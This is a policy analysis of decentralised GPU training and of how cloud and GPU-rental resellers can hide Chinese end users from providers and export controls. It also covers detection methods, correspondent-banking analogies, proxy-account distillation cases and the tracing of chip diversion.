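Engineers commonly train a large model by keeping several copies of it on different groups of GPUs and giving each copy different text. After each batch of text, every copy has a set of corrections to the model, called gradients. The copies must exchange these and apply the average before any of them can start the next batch.

A model with 8.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produces 17.2 gigabytes of corrections at two bytes each. The standard method sends about twice that, or 34.4 gigabytes, over each participant's connection. At 50 gigabytes per second, a plausible speed between servers in a data centre, the exchange takes 0.7 seconds. Over a 200-megabit-per-second internet connection, it takes about 23 minutes, and the GPUs are idle for most of that time. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, similarly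 estimate that one exchange over a home connection takes tens of minutes.

Machines also fail or go offline. Even in a professional data centre, Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. When one machine drops out, standard training software stops the whole job and restarts it from the last saved copy. This is tolerable when the operator owns the machines and keeps spares. On a marketplace, an owner may switch a machine off without warning, and Vast.ai pauses its cheaper "interruptible" rentals when someone else bids more.

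A company training a model also has to trust the machine's owner with its data, because someone with full control of a machine can generally read the contents of a container running on it. Dispersed's terms warn users about data theft, ransomware and compromised firmware, and say that some owners may be "bad actors" who joined only to attack users' systems. An AI company's training data and unfinished model may be its most valuable assets. A data-centre operator could steal them too, but it is bound by a contract, has a known address and would risk its reputation.

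### Training results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have found ways to avoid much of the communication problem, such as exchanging results less often. If each copy trains alone for a hundred batches before an exchange, the 23 minutes average out to about 14 seconds per batch. The copies diverge between exchanges, so a good method has to combine them without making the model worse.

Another way is to send less data each time. In *SPICE* (2026), workers exchange only part of their parameters, with different partners each round. Each worker records what it left out so that later exchanges can correct for it.

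A large model can also be split into stages, with each machine holding some of the layers and passing on intermediate results instead of the full set of corrections. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that this gets relatively easier as models grow. Doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data sent to the next machine, so the GPUs spend more of their time computing. The same paper describes a public run in 2025 that trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way, and says progress may be further along than many researchers realise.

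*Agora* is the strongest demonstration so far. 330 volunteered machines, mostly with consumer GPUs on internet connections, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters from start to finish, using 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The run continued even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The result was close to that of a reference run in a data centre, and the system achieved 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a central cluster of H100s.

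The run used a modest amount of computing, however. It processed about 170,000 tokens per second, at 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of pooled capacity, so the pool's nominal capacity was about 40,500 trillion operations per second. That equals 41 H100s at roughly 990 trillion each. At 63% efficiency, the pool did the work of about 26 H100s in one place, or just over three servers. Aw's cluster in Brisbane had at least 2,400. If the speech company's 512 GPUs in Johor were H100s, they could do the whole run in about two days.

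Smaller experiments also show that training over the internet works at this scale. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) trained a model with two billion parameters on 16 separate Nvidia L40S cards, with results comparable to central training. The model was a mixture of experts, which has many specialised parts but uses only a few at a time. This design suits distant machines because they can share less data and each needs less memory.

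The survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) cites a method that joins whole clusters over slow connections and works for models of up to 100 billion parameters. Most of the data exchange still happens over fast links inside each cluster. A marketplace renter with many eight-GPU servers would be somewhere between the two cases, because the links inside each server are fast but the connections between servers are slow. Renting many such servers may be the most promising way to train a larger model on marketplace machines, though it requires far more money and engineering than renting one.

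These results make it hard to defend the old claim that nobody can train a serious model over the internet. But none of these papers reports training a leading model that way, and a company with the money to try would usually find it simpler to use one connected cluster.

### Running and adapting models

Scattered machines are much better suited to inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, than to training. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits in the memory of a good gaming card. Each machine can hold its own copy and answer requests without communicating with the others. If one goes offline, the next request goes to another. The advantage shrinks when a model is too large for one server, because the servers holding its parts then have to exchange data for every word the model produces.

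Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a comparatively small amount of new data, often fits on a single server with fast links between its GPUs. Larger jobs can now be spread across GPUs linked by slow connections. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting models over connections of about 200 megabits per second. Compression made the work more than 40 times faster than uncompressed training over the same connections, with no loss of quality. This doesn't mean that the system would beat a data centre. The paper and *Agora* both come from Pluralis Research, which develops systems of this kind.

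The security problem remains for both uses, but it can be less serious. A laboratory that runs a model anyone can download has no secret model to lose, although the machine's owner may still be able to read the laboratory's data and its users' questions.

A marketplace could therefore meet a need like Shenzhen University's in 2024, when it spent about $28,000 on an AWS account. At io.net's April 2026 price of $2.20 an hour for an H100, that sum would rent a server with eight of them for a little over two months, or the speech company's 512 GPUs for about one day.

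### The case for open access

The platforms have a good argument for making it easy to join. A student can start on Vast.ai with $5, and io.net has users in more than 130 countries, some of whom would pay more in bank fees than for a small rental. Avraham and colleagues write that a few companies control the development of leading models because only they can assemble large clusters, while universities and individuals own a lot of unused hardware. According to Law in Action, American cloud companies objected to the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for checks on foreign users, arguing that the rule would not prevent abuse and could damage customers' trust and the companies' own competitiveness.

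Some platforms already ask for identification and still accept small customers. Dispersed asks everyone for a name and address, and a marketplace run by Solidus AI Tech checks the identity of people and businesses before they can use it. Such checks do deter some people, particularly those without the required documents, and a student renting one gaming card hardly matters to export control.

Checks that depend on the size of the rental would answer much of this objection. At io.net's price, 512 H100s cost about $27,000 a day, and it is reasonable to ask a customer who spends that much to identify itself and its owners. But the size of a rental can be hard to measure. A platform with accounts can look for customers who have opened several, but on a token network one renter can hold many wallets, so its leases look like those of many small users. The rental of a linked cluster is easier to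 notice, because the cluster's owner rents it out as a block and knows how much one wallet has taken.

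## Why checks on nationality, billing address and location miss the user

A cloud provider that identifies its customers typically collects a company name, the signatory's name, a certificate of incorporation, a billing address and a means of payment, and logs the IP address of each login. These records describe the account holder or its connection. If the end user is a different organisation, the records can all be accurate and the provider still won't know whose work it is running.

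### One rental, four sets of records

Suppose the speech company in Shenzhen again wants 512 GPUs in Johor for three months, this time from an American provider that runs machines there. The speech company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur has an office, a Malaysian director and six engineers. The subsidiary buys the computing from a reseller in Singapore, which holds the account with the provider. None of the four companies is on a US restricted list, and all of them tell the truth.

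| Company | What its records show | Question that would reveal the Shenzhen parent |
|---|---|---|
| American provider | The reseller's name, Singapore address and bank; logins from Kuala Lumpur | To the reseller: which company will use the machines, and where is its ultimate parent's headquarters? |
| Singapore reseller | The subsidiary's name, certificate, director and Kuala Lumpur address | To the subsidiary: who owns you, and who decides what you run? |
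| Malaysian subsidiary | Its shareholder, its budget and its instructions from Shenzhen | None; it knows |
| Shenzhen parent | The training data, the finished model and the reason for the rental | None; it is the end user |

The reseller can tell the provider who owns the subsidiary only if it has already asked. It may not have, since it needs only a certificate of incorporation and a director's passport to open an account and send an invoice.

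The reseller could quickly find out who owns the subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, because Malaysian companies file their shareholders' names with the Companies Commission of Malaysia. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the commission's filings show Singapore's Megaspeed as the parent of Speedmatrix. A search on the subsidiary would bring up the Shenzhen company in the same way, unless a Cayman holding company stood between them. The provider can't do this search because it doesn't have the subsidiary's name.

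The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters seeking case-by-case review of H200-class sales to China or Macau to list certain remote users of the chips. These are users in eight countries, including China, and users elsewhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of the eight. The exporter must get the names from the buyer or from anyone else in the deal who has them. Such a list would reveal the Shenzhen parent, but the requirement covers only chips bound for China and Macau. For most of 2026, therefore, a company selling licensed H200s to a data centre in Shanghai had to find out more about remote users than one selling more powerful chips to a data centre in Johor.

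### Names on a list

Screening software compares the name on an account with official lists, such as the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with lists from other agencies. A clean result means that no listed party had a similar name on the day of the search. Similarity is hard to judge for Chinese companies because their legal names are in Chinese characters and they may use several English versions. Software that matches strictly enough to avoid flagging many unrelated firms will miss some listed ones.

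In the example, the software would find no match even if the provider had all four names. The US rules of 2023 and November 2026 depend on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, and no official list contains every company headquartered in China.

Name screening can miss a customer whose parent company is on the Entity List, because a listing doesn't cover separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that a listing does cover the company's branch in the same country, even if the branch uses another name. BIS was concerned that listed companies could form new companies abroad and deceive exporters.

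The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the Affiliates Rule to deal with this, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the rule's suspension through 10 January 2027, so it was not in force when BIS listed Megaspeed's affiliates individually on 23 November. If the rule returns, name screening will cover even less of what the law requires. BIS acknowledged that the Consolidated Screening List would no longer be exhaustive, because it would omit the affiliates the rule adds.

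Tan reports that, in response to the November listings, Malaysia's investment authority will advise every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies. The trade ministry said only two of them, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, are Malaysian. A third, PT Megaspeed International, is Indonesian and neither runs nor rents space in a data centre in Malaysia. Speedmatrix had reportedly been operating Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. Checking customers' names against the Entity List would not have flagged Speedmatrix before 23 November. It would now, but it would still miss a new company set up by the same owners.

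### The signatory, the certificate and the invoice

A passport proves the signer's citizenship but doesn't show whose instructions the signer follows. In the example, the provider sees a Singaporean's passport and the reseller sees a Malaysian's, and both are genuine. If INF Tech's founder, an American citizen, signed for the racks in Jakarta, a nationality check would have classed a Shanghai business as American. Nvidia reportedly checked the owners and executives of buyers such as Megaspeed, which covered more people but still measured citizenship rather than control.

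The country of registration is an equally poor guide to who the user is, because a certificate of incorporation proves only that a company exists under a particular country's law. The provider gets a Singapore certificate and the reseller gets a Malaysian one, just as RiCloud could show an American one.

A billing address is even weaker evidence of who uses the service, because it shows only where invoices go. Providers collect it largely to charge the right sales tax. A provider may bill a reseller in Singapore, which then bills an office in Kuala Lumpur. When customers buy AWS through a distributor, the billing address is the distributor's. An address that doesn't match the rest of the file is only weak evidence of concealment, since many ordinary companies send their invoices to an accounting centre in another country. A German manufacturer, for example, may pay its bills from Poland.

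Checking more of these documents doesn't help much, because they are not independent of one another. When the account holder is a reseller in Singapore, its certificate, billing address and probably its signatory will all be from Singapore. Together, they establish only that the provider's customer is a Singapore company.

### The card and the internet address

When a customer pays by card, the card number's first digits identify the bank that issued it, and therefore usually a country. In some countries the seller can also check whether the billing address matches the one the bank has on file. A successful payment proves that the card works and that the payer had its details. The bank has identified its customer, and for a company it may have recorded the beneficial owner, but it doesn't send that information to the seller.

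A card's billing address rarely matters for a rental of this size. At io.net's April 2026 price of $2.20 per GPU-hour, 512 GPUs cost about $2.4 million for 90 days, and few companies put that on a card. The subsidiary would more likely pay the reseller by bank transfer, and the reseller would pay the provider from its own account. The provider's bank statement then shows a payment from a Singapore company's account at a Singapore bank. The money may have come from Shenzhen as a loan or capital contribution to the subsidiary, which is how parent companies ordinarily fund subsidiaries. Only the subsidiary and its bank would see that transfer.

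Commercial databases usually match an IP address to the right country, though they are less reliable about the city. But the address belongs to the last network on the connection's route, and the user may be somewhere else. Many companies send all their staff's traffic through one office for security, so an engineer at home in Penang and another on a business trip in Tokyo can both appear to be in Kuala Lumpur.

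In the example the address is accurate as well, because the six engineers are in Kuala Lumpur, where they start the training runs and fix them when they fail. Their colleagues in Shenzhen chose the data, wrote the program and will receive the model. The provider can't detect this division of labour from a Malaysian login, but it may learn more by looking at what the machines are doing.

A login from China also doesn't prove that the customer is Chinese. An American car maker's engineers in Shanghai and a Danish consultant in a Beijing hotel both need to use their employers' cloud accounts. If the provider blocked every Chinese IP address, it would interrupt their work and still let the speech company's rental through.

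### How often the name reaches the provider

In the example, the Shenzhen parent's name has to pass through three exchanges to reach the provider. The parent must allow the subsidiary to disclose it, the subsidiary must tell the reseller, and the reseller must tell the provider. Suppose each of them passes the name on correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the others do. The chance that it arrives is then

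0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%.

If the user's name passes through three exchanges and each works nine times out of ten, roughly one rental in four would reach the provider with the wrong user's name or none. Adding a second reseller would reduce the share of rentals that arrive with the right name to 66%. For the right name to arrive 90% of the time through three exchanges, each would have to work about 96.5% of the time.

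The calculation probably overstates how often the user's name reaches the provider, because it treats every failure as an accident. The 90% figure may be fair for careless mistakes, but a customer with a reason to hide will withhold its name every time, and a reseller that fears losing a sale may prefer not to pass it on. The 27% of rentals whose user the provider can't identify would therefore include a disproportionate share of those that matter to export control.

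### Two hundred hidden accounts in a hundred thousand

A provider that doesn't trust its forms can test all its accounts for signs of a hidden owner. Suppose it has 100,000 accounts, and Chinese companies secretly control 200 of them. The provider buys a test that catches 80% of the hidden accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

- Of the 200 hidden accounts, the test flags 160 and misses 40.
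- Of the other 99,800 accounts, it wrongly flags 1,996.

The provider now has 2,156 flagged accounts, of which about 7% are really hidden, or more than twelve false alarms for every true one. Hidden accounts are so rare that even a small error rate on the other accounts produces more flags than a high success rate on the hidden ones. The test's 80% catch rate therefore doesn't justify closing every account it flags.

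The test is still useful despite its false alarms. If each flagged account takes an hour to review, one analyst can get through them all in a little over a year, which a large cloud company can afford. The harm depends on what the provider does in the meantime. Suspending accounts before reviewing them would cut off nearly 2,000 legitimate customers from their machines, while asking those customers about their owners would take most of them only a few minutes.

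Testing fewer accounts also helps. Suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 accounts rent enough GPUs to train a serious model, and 100 of those are hidden accounts. If the provider tests only these 1,000, the same test catches 80 hidden accounts and wrongly flags 18 others. The provider misses most of the small hidden users, but a laboratory renting one server for a few months is a much smaller concern than a company renting hundreds.

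### Nested accounts at banks

Banks have long dealt with their customers' customers. A Malaysian bank that wants to make dollar payments opens an account at an American bank, called a correspondent account, and sends its own customers' payments through it. The American bank's customer is the Malaysian bank. If the Malaysian bank lets a smaller bank in Laos use the account too, the Laotian bank's account is "nested" inside the first one, and the American bank is handling payments for people who are two banks removed from it. In the cloud example, the American bank corresponds to the provider and the Malaysian bank to the reseller.

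American bank regulators agree on how to inspect for this through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering), an American bank must investigate a foreign bank that has an account with it, but there is "no general requirement" to investigate the foreign bank's customers. The American bank must consider the foreign bank's business and markets, what it will use the account for, how well its home country supervises it, and its record on money laundering. It must also periodically compare the account's activity with the activity the foreign bank told it to expect.

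The rules are stricter for certain foreign banks, such as those with an offshore licence that bars them from serving local customers. For these, the American bank must take reasonable steps to find out whether other foreign banks use the account and, as appropriate, which ones. If the foreign bank isn't publicly traded, the American bank must also identify everyone who owns or controls at least 10% of any class of its shares. Close relatives, including cousins, count as one person, so a family can't avoid the threshold by dividing its shares.

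The closest equivalent to a resold cloud account is what FFIEC calls a payable-through account, which lets a foreign bank's customers use an American bank's services directly. A reseller that gives its login to the subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur does much the same thing. When one of the higher-risk foreign banks has such an account, the American bank must ask who has authority to direct transactions and who ultimately owns the money. The equivalent questions for a cloud account would be who decides what runs on the machines and who gets the results. A truthful answer to either would reveal the company in Shenzhen.

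Banks also need a plan for when they can't get the information. They may refuse to open the account, suspend activity, close the account or report suspicious activity to the government. A foreign bank has to supply a required certification within 30 days of opening an account, and again at least every three years, or the American bank must close all its correspondent accounts with that bank, according to FFIEC. Cloud providers have had no such deadline for resellers that never respond.

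The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, sets international standards. Its Recommendation 13, as given in *FATF Recommendation 13 correspondent banking* from its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, requires a bank in a correspondent relationship to assess the other bank's controls and establish clearly which bank is responsible for what. Senior managers must approve each new relationship. A cloud provider could adopt all of this quite easily by asking a reseller how it checks its customers, reviewing a sample of its files, and having somebody above the sales team sign off.

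The comparison has limits, though. The American bank can rely to some extent on the Malaysian bank because Malaysia's central bank licenses and inspects it. Nobody licenses resellers of GPU time, so a provider that relies on a reseller's checks does so without a supervisor's backing. An American bank also processes every payment through the account, while the provider of a bare-metal cluster may see little of what its customer does. A provider that follows the banking model therefore has to be stricter with its resellers than banks are with one another, or ask about the end user directly.

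After regulators punished some banks for serving risky customers, other banks stopped serving whole groups of such customers. FATF (2016) calls this "de-risking" and says it is not in line with its recommendations. It can exclude people from the financial system and make money laundering harder to detect, because payments move to less transparent channels. The chip sellers' reported refusals to supply neoclouds that have Chinese customers may have a similar effect on the rental trade.

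### The burden on people of Chinese origin

Nationality is easy to check because people already have passports. But a nationality check would flag a Chinese doctoral student in Toronto who rents one GPU for her thesis and has no connection to any restricted company. It would also flag a Chinese citizen who runs a software firm in Singapore. If the provider guesses nationality from names or faces, it will flag people who aren't Chinese citizens too. About three-quarters of Singapore's citizens and more than a fifth of Malaysia's are ethnically Chinese, so such guesses would be worthless and insulting in the two countries at the centre of this trade.

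These people would face most of the false alarms, and the provider would gain little from the check. In the example, a Singaporean signs for the reseller and a Malaysian for the subsidiary, so the check clears the speech company's rental and flags the student. The check probably works worst on the customers it is meant for, because a company that wants to hide can find a local director, while a person with nothing to hide uses her own name and passport.

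These checks may also create legal problems. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 protects the right to make contracts regardless of race, and the Supreme Court held in 1987 that this covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics. Screening customers only by citizenship might survive a challenge under that law, but screening them by surname would be much harder to defend.

Nobody's citizenship changes the result of the headquarters tests for chips and remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule requires sellers and data centres to look for ownership or control by persons "in" China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. Read literally, "in" refers to where the owners are, so the rule would not cover the software founder in Singapore. Supporters of nationality checks do have some arguments. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens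 and organisations to support intelligence work, and the government can put pressure on people abroad through relatives at home. American export law also uses nationality in one place, its rule on passing on technical knowledge, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country.

It is fairer and more useful to test who controls the customer. The banking standard published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, uses FATF's definition of a beneficial owner, which includes people on whose behalf somebody carries out a transaction and those with "ultimate effective control" of a company. A provider that applied it would ask the subsidiary who can replace its director, who approves its budget and who will receive the finished model. If the subsidiary answered truthfully,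 it would name the company in Shenzhen each time. The student in Toronto would answer that she controls her own account, and the provider would not need to ask anything more.

Exporters can also look for signs of control without checking anyone's passport. According to the Federal Register, BIS listed large minority stakes and overlapping boards of directors among the warning signs that should make an exporter look further. An exporter can check both in company documents. BIS acknowledged, however, that in some countries ownership is opaque and accurate records are hard to get. A test of control will therefore sometimes be inconclusive in cases where a passport check would have given a quick but wrong answer.

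A control test can become a nationality test if the provider asks only customers with Chinese names for an ownership chart, since the whole burden still falls on them. The provider can avoid this by asking every customer above a spending threshold, like the one that would suit the marketplaces. Most of those customers would be companies that already have such a chart for their bank.

### Why providers and resellers don't ask

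Simple, obvious questions would reveal the Shenzhen parent, but the people in a position to ask them earn money from the sale. Suppose the reseller keeps 5% of the $2.4 million rental, or about $120,000. If it asks who owns the subsidiary and learns that a company in Shenzhen does, it may have to tell the provider, which may refuse the business. The subsidiary can then go to another reseller that doesn't ask. The first reseller loses the $120,000, and the speech company still gets its GPUs.

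The provider is in a similar position. It has expensive machines to fill, and a reseller that pays on time and takes 512 GPUs at once is a very good customer. Checking owners costs money, slows down sign-ups and mostly annoys legitimate customers. A provider that checks when its competitors don't takes on all of these disadvantages, while any benefit goes to American national security rather than to its shareholders.

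Legal rules can make this worse. According to Morrison Foerster, the new licence requirement for chips bound for data centres with large Chinese customers applies when the party shipping or transferring the chips has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, of how the data centre will use them. A salesperson could easily conclude that it is safer not to find out. The legal definition is meant to prevent this by letting officials infer knowledge from evidence that somebody deliberately avoided the facts. But deliberate avoidance is hard to prove against a company that asked all the usual questions and kept all the answers, like the American provider in the example, whose records contain no mention of Shenzhen.

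Under the Affiliates Rule, BIS can hold an exporter liable for an unauthorised shipment even if the exporter didn't know who owned the buyer. The Federal Register says exporters have an "affirmative duty" to determine ownership. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of the buyer but can't work out how much must settle the question before shipping, apply for a licence or find an exception that covers the sale. The rule is suspended until January 2027, so an exporter that has never asked a Malaysian buyer about its owners can't yet be liable under it.

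## How hidden customers are found

A cloud provider can learn something about a customer from its account activity, even if it never asks who owns the customer. Outsiders rarely see that activity, so journalists, researchers and governments rely on tenders, customs records, company filings and people who know about a deal. Since November 2026 they have also had a way to test published AI models for traces of the chips used to produce them.

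### What an account's activity can show

Suppose the speech company's 512 GPUs in Johor are running, and the provider has only the Singapore reseller's name. The provider still knows how many GPUs the account holds and for how long, because it bills for them. Over 90 days, 512 GPUs add up to about 1.1 million GPU-hours, enough to train a serious language model. If the provider's records list the account holder as a small consultancy, the mismatch is a good reason to ask questions, and the provider can spot it without access to the customer's data. This check works badly on resellers, though, because a reseller is expected to buy more computing than it could use itself.

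A customer's pattern of GPU use gives some idea of the work being done. Training keeps every GPU busy around the clock for weeks, while a service that answers people's questions is busier when its users are awake. In many countries the time of the daily peak would also hint at where those users live, but it seldom helps in this trade because all of China keeps the same time as Singapore and Malaysia.

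The provider's network equipment records how much data leaves the cluster and which internet address it goes to, even if the data is encrypted. A training customer typically uploads a lot of data at the start and downloads a finished model at the end. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and downloading it over a one-gigabit connection takes about four and a half hours. A transfer like that to an address in Shenzhen would be good evidence of who receives the model. If the file goes to a storage service in Singapore, the provider can't see where it goes next. Traffic records also miss data that people carry by hand, such as the 80 terabytes that the four engineers from Beijing took to Malaysia in suitcases.

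Login addresses are weak evidence of a user's country, but they can link accounts. If four companies log in from the same office, pay from the same bank account and start work within minutes of one another, they may well be one organisation, but they may also be four clients of the same accounting firm, or four subsidiaries that have never hidden their parent company.

Combining signals helps because each one has innocent explanations. In the earlier example of 100,000 accounts, a test flagged 2,156, of which 160 were hidden. Suppose a second signal, such as a shared payment method, appears in half of the hidden accounts and 2% of the others. Requiring both signals leaves 80 hidden accounts and about 40 innocent ones, which raises the hidden share of flagged accounts from 7% to two-thirds. This improvement requires the signals to be independent. If both come from the same cause, such as a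 reseller that pays for all its customers and routes them through one office, the second signal adds very little.

### Bare metal, privacy and the reseller's files

The provider has no software on a bare-metal server to report which programs are running, but it can still measure electricity, heat and network traffic. These measurements may show that 64 servers are training a model, but not which model or who will get it. Encryption also hides the contents of files and connections.

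Providers have good reasons not to inspect customers' data, even where they could. A hospital or a car maker would not rent a machine if the owner might read the files on it, and contracts usually promise that the owner won't. Data-protection law, particularly in Europe, also limits what a provider may do with personal information in its logs. Billing records and traffic totals raise fewer of these problems, so they are more practical for routine monitoring.

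A reseller's customer records would often show who is using the cloud service, but the provider may have no right to see them. Ordinary reselling also looks a lot like concealment, because one payer covers many unrelated users who log in from several countries. Software that looks for linked accounts will therefore flag honest resellers. If the provider exempts resellers to avoid these false alarms, it also exempts any customers hidden behind them.

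### Anthropic's fraudulent accounts

The best recent figures on hidden Chinese customers concern access to AI models, not GPU rental. Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Users can get around the ban through proxy services, in effect unauthorised resellers, which open accounts and use them to relay customers' requests.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

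Alibaba's campaign was larger. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Spread evenly, that is about 26 exchanges per account per day. An office worker could easily reach that number, so a limit on each account's use would have missed many of the accounts.

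Anthropic found the campaigns largely by looking for connections between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. To identify the labs, Anthropic compared internet addresses and request metadata (information that accompanies a request's text). It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms.

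Outsiders largely can't check these attributions, because the evidence is in Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with the labs. Anthropic also had more detailed evidence than a GPU provider normally would. A provider could compare payments, timing and addresses, but it doesn't see the work on a bare-metal cluster as a series of labelled requests.

Anthropic doesn't say how long detection usually takes. It caught MiniMax's campaign before the lab released the model it was training, but the campaign had produced more than 13 million exchanges by the February report. The Alibaba campaign in the letter covers 45 days. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. Either the traffic grew and continued well past the dates in the letter, or Anthropic later recognised more of it as Alibaba's.

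Removing accounts often had only a brief effect. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In another case, Anthropic banned a platform that served life-science researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was using subscriptions registered to new identities. The platform had also reached Claude through a service that, as a privacy feature, kept no record of the content, so investigators had less to examine.

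Anthropic now tries to connect proxy accounts to the organisation behind them and act against the whole group at once. This can still require investigating who is behind a company. Anthropic says MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the service was meant to collect training data.

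### Funnull's rented addresses

Funnull, a Chinese content delivery network, hid from cloud providers in a similar way. Such networks distribute websites across machines in many countries so that pages load quickly. Funnull's clients were mostly criminals who ran fake trading platforms, gambling sites and shopping scams, according to *Infrastructure Laundering* by the American security firm Silent Push.

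Funnull rented more than 1,200 internet addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. It appears to have used stolen or fraudulent accounts, or accounts that other people opened for it. Each provider therefore saw a series of separate customers. In December 2024, nearly 40% of Funnull's addresses belonged to the two companies.

Silent Push could see the connection from outside because websites have to be public. Computers find a website by looking up its name in the internet's directory, the domain name system, which returns a numerical address. Funnull pointed its clients' website names to a few names of its own, and these pointed to the rented addresses. Researchers who looked up three of Funnull's names could list the addresses it was using at the time. A cloud provider could have run the same search only if it already knew which names to look up.

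Amazon or Microsoft removed most of the rented addresses within a few weeks, and some within days, but Funnull acquired new ones every few weeks. It had used Microsoft addresses since at least 2021 and kept some for long periods. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that when the researchers checked again in January 2025, three months after publishing their first findings, dozens of the same Amazon and Microsoft addresses were still forwarding Funnull's traffic.

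Amazon said it had already been suspending the accounts before it saw the research, and that it lost money because Funnull never paid for what it used. It objected to the term "infrastructure laundering", arguing that using a cloud address doesn't make abuse harder to detect or block. Zach Edwards of Silent Push was surprised that Amazon had caught the activity more than 1,200 times without connecting the addresses to a single Chinese network. Amazon and Edwards may both be right, because a company can close individual accounts quickly and still be slow to recognise that they belong to the same customer.

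The US Treasury sanctioned Funnull in May 2025. It linked the company to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam websites reported to the FBI, according to Silent Push's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions FUNNULL CDN, FBI Issues Advisory Warning*. American victims had reported losses of more than $200 million.

Losing an account would probably disrupt a hidden customer with a large GPU cluster more than it disrupted Funnull. Opening another account may take minutes, but finding 512 linked GPUs during a shortage can take weeks. If the provider closed the speech company's account halfway through its run, the company could resume from its last saved copy of the model, provided it had stored one elsewhere. It would still need another cluster, another contract and time to move the data. A marketplace customer who needs only one server is closer to Funnull's position.

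Researchers can't find such a customer the way they found Funnull, because a training cluster doesn't have to publish anything.

### What tenders, customs records and insiders reveal

*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026), published on 9 September, shows how much investigators can find in documents. It traces three likely routes by which chips, rather than cloud rentals, reach Chinese users.

In contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* says that buyers often placed the chips inside large orders covering many products. A search of contract titles would miss these purchases, so researchers had to read the equipment lists. Regional resellers without established licences to sell Nvidia products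 handled many of the deals.

The examples vary in strength. A state telecommunications institute was awarded four A100s, so both the chip and the buyer are clear. The entry for Peking University's health science centre lists restricted networking equipment and a Huawei server, but no particular GPU. A tender from Shanghai Maritime University had not yet led to a contract. None of these documents necessarily shows when a chip entered China, and some A100s arrived before the first controls in October 2022.

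In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or around 450 chips at $30,000 each, which is fewer than the speech company rents in the Johor example. The researchers used company ownership records to trace the third route, which concerns Megaspeed. The study's $4.6 billion figure covers all of Megaspeed's Nvidia imports from 2022 to 2025, so it would be wrong to count it as smuggling or add it to the figures for the other two routes.

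C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, because they cover a short period and include only chips named in documents. This is plausible, but the documents can't show how large the undercount is.

Other researchers have searched far more records. In 2024, C4ADS examined over 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records for the data company WireScreen and traced 374 companies involved in such purchases. However, according to The Wire China, official data conceals some buyers' names, which generally means the buyer is a state-controlled organisation with something to protect.

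These methods are less useful for finding rental customers. Tenders like those in the 2024 Reuters review don't cover private companies, and customs data doesn't record logins. Company filings can reveal a provider's Chinese owners, as they did for CBS News, without identifying its customers.

Most of what the public knows about large rentals therefore comes from people's accounts of them. Unnamed sources told reporters about INF Tech's part in the Jakarta deal and identified Tencent as Datasection's customer, and Derek Aw described his own Brisbane cluster. A large deal is much more likely to be reported than a laboratory's rental of four servers, because it involves more companies and more employees who might talk.

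### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

A model can also carry evidence of the hardware that produced it. On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported such evidence in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Unemployment Labs is a nonprofit led by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher. Its test needs only a model's weights, or parameters, which these companies publish for anyone to download.

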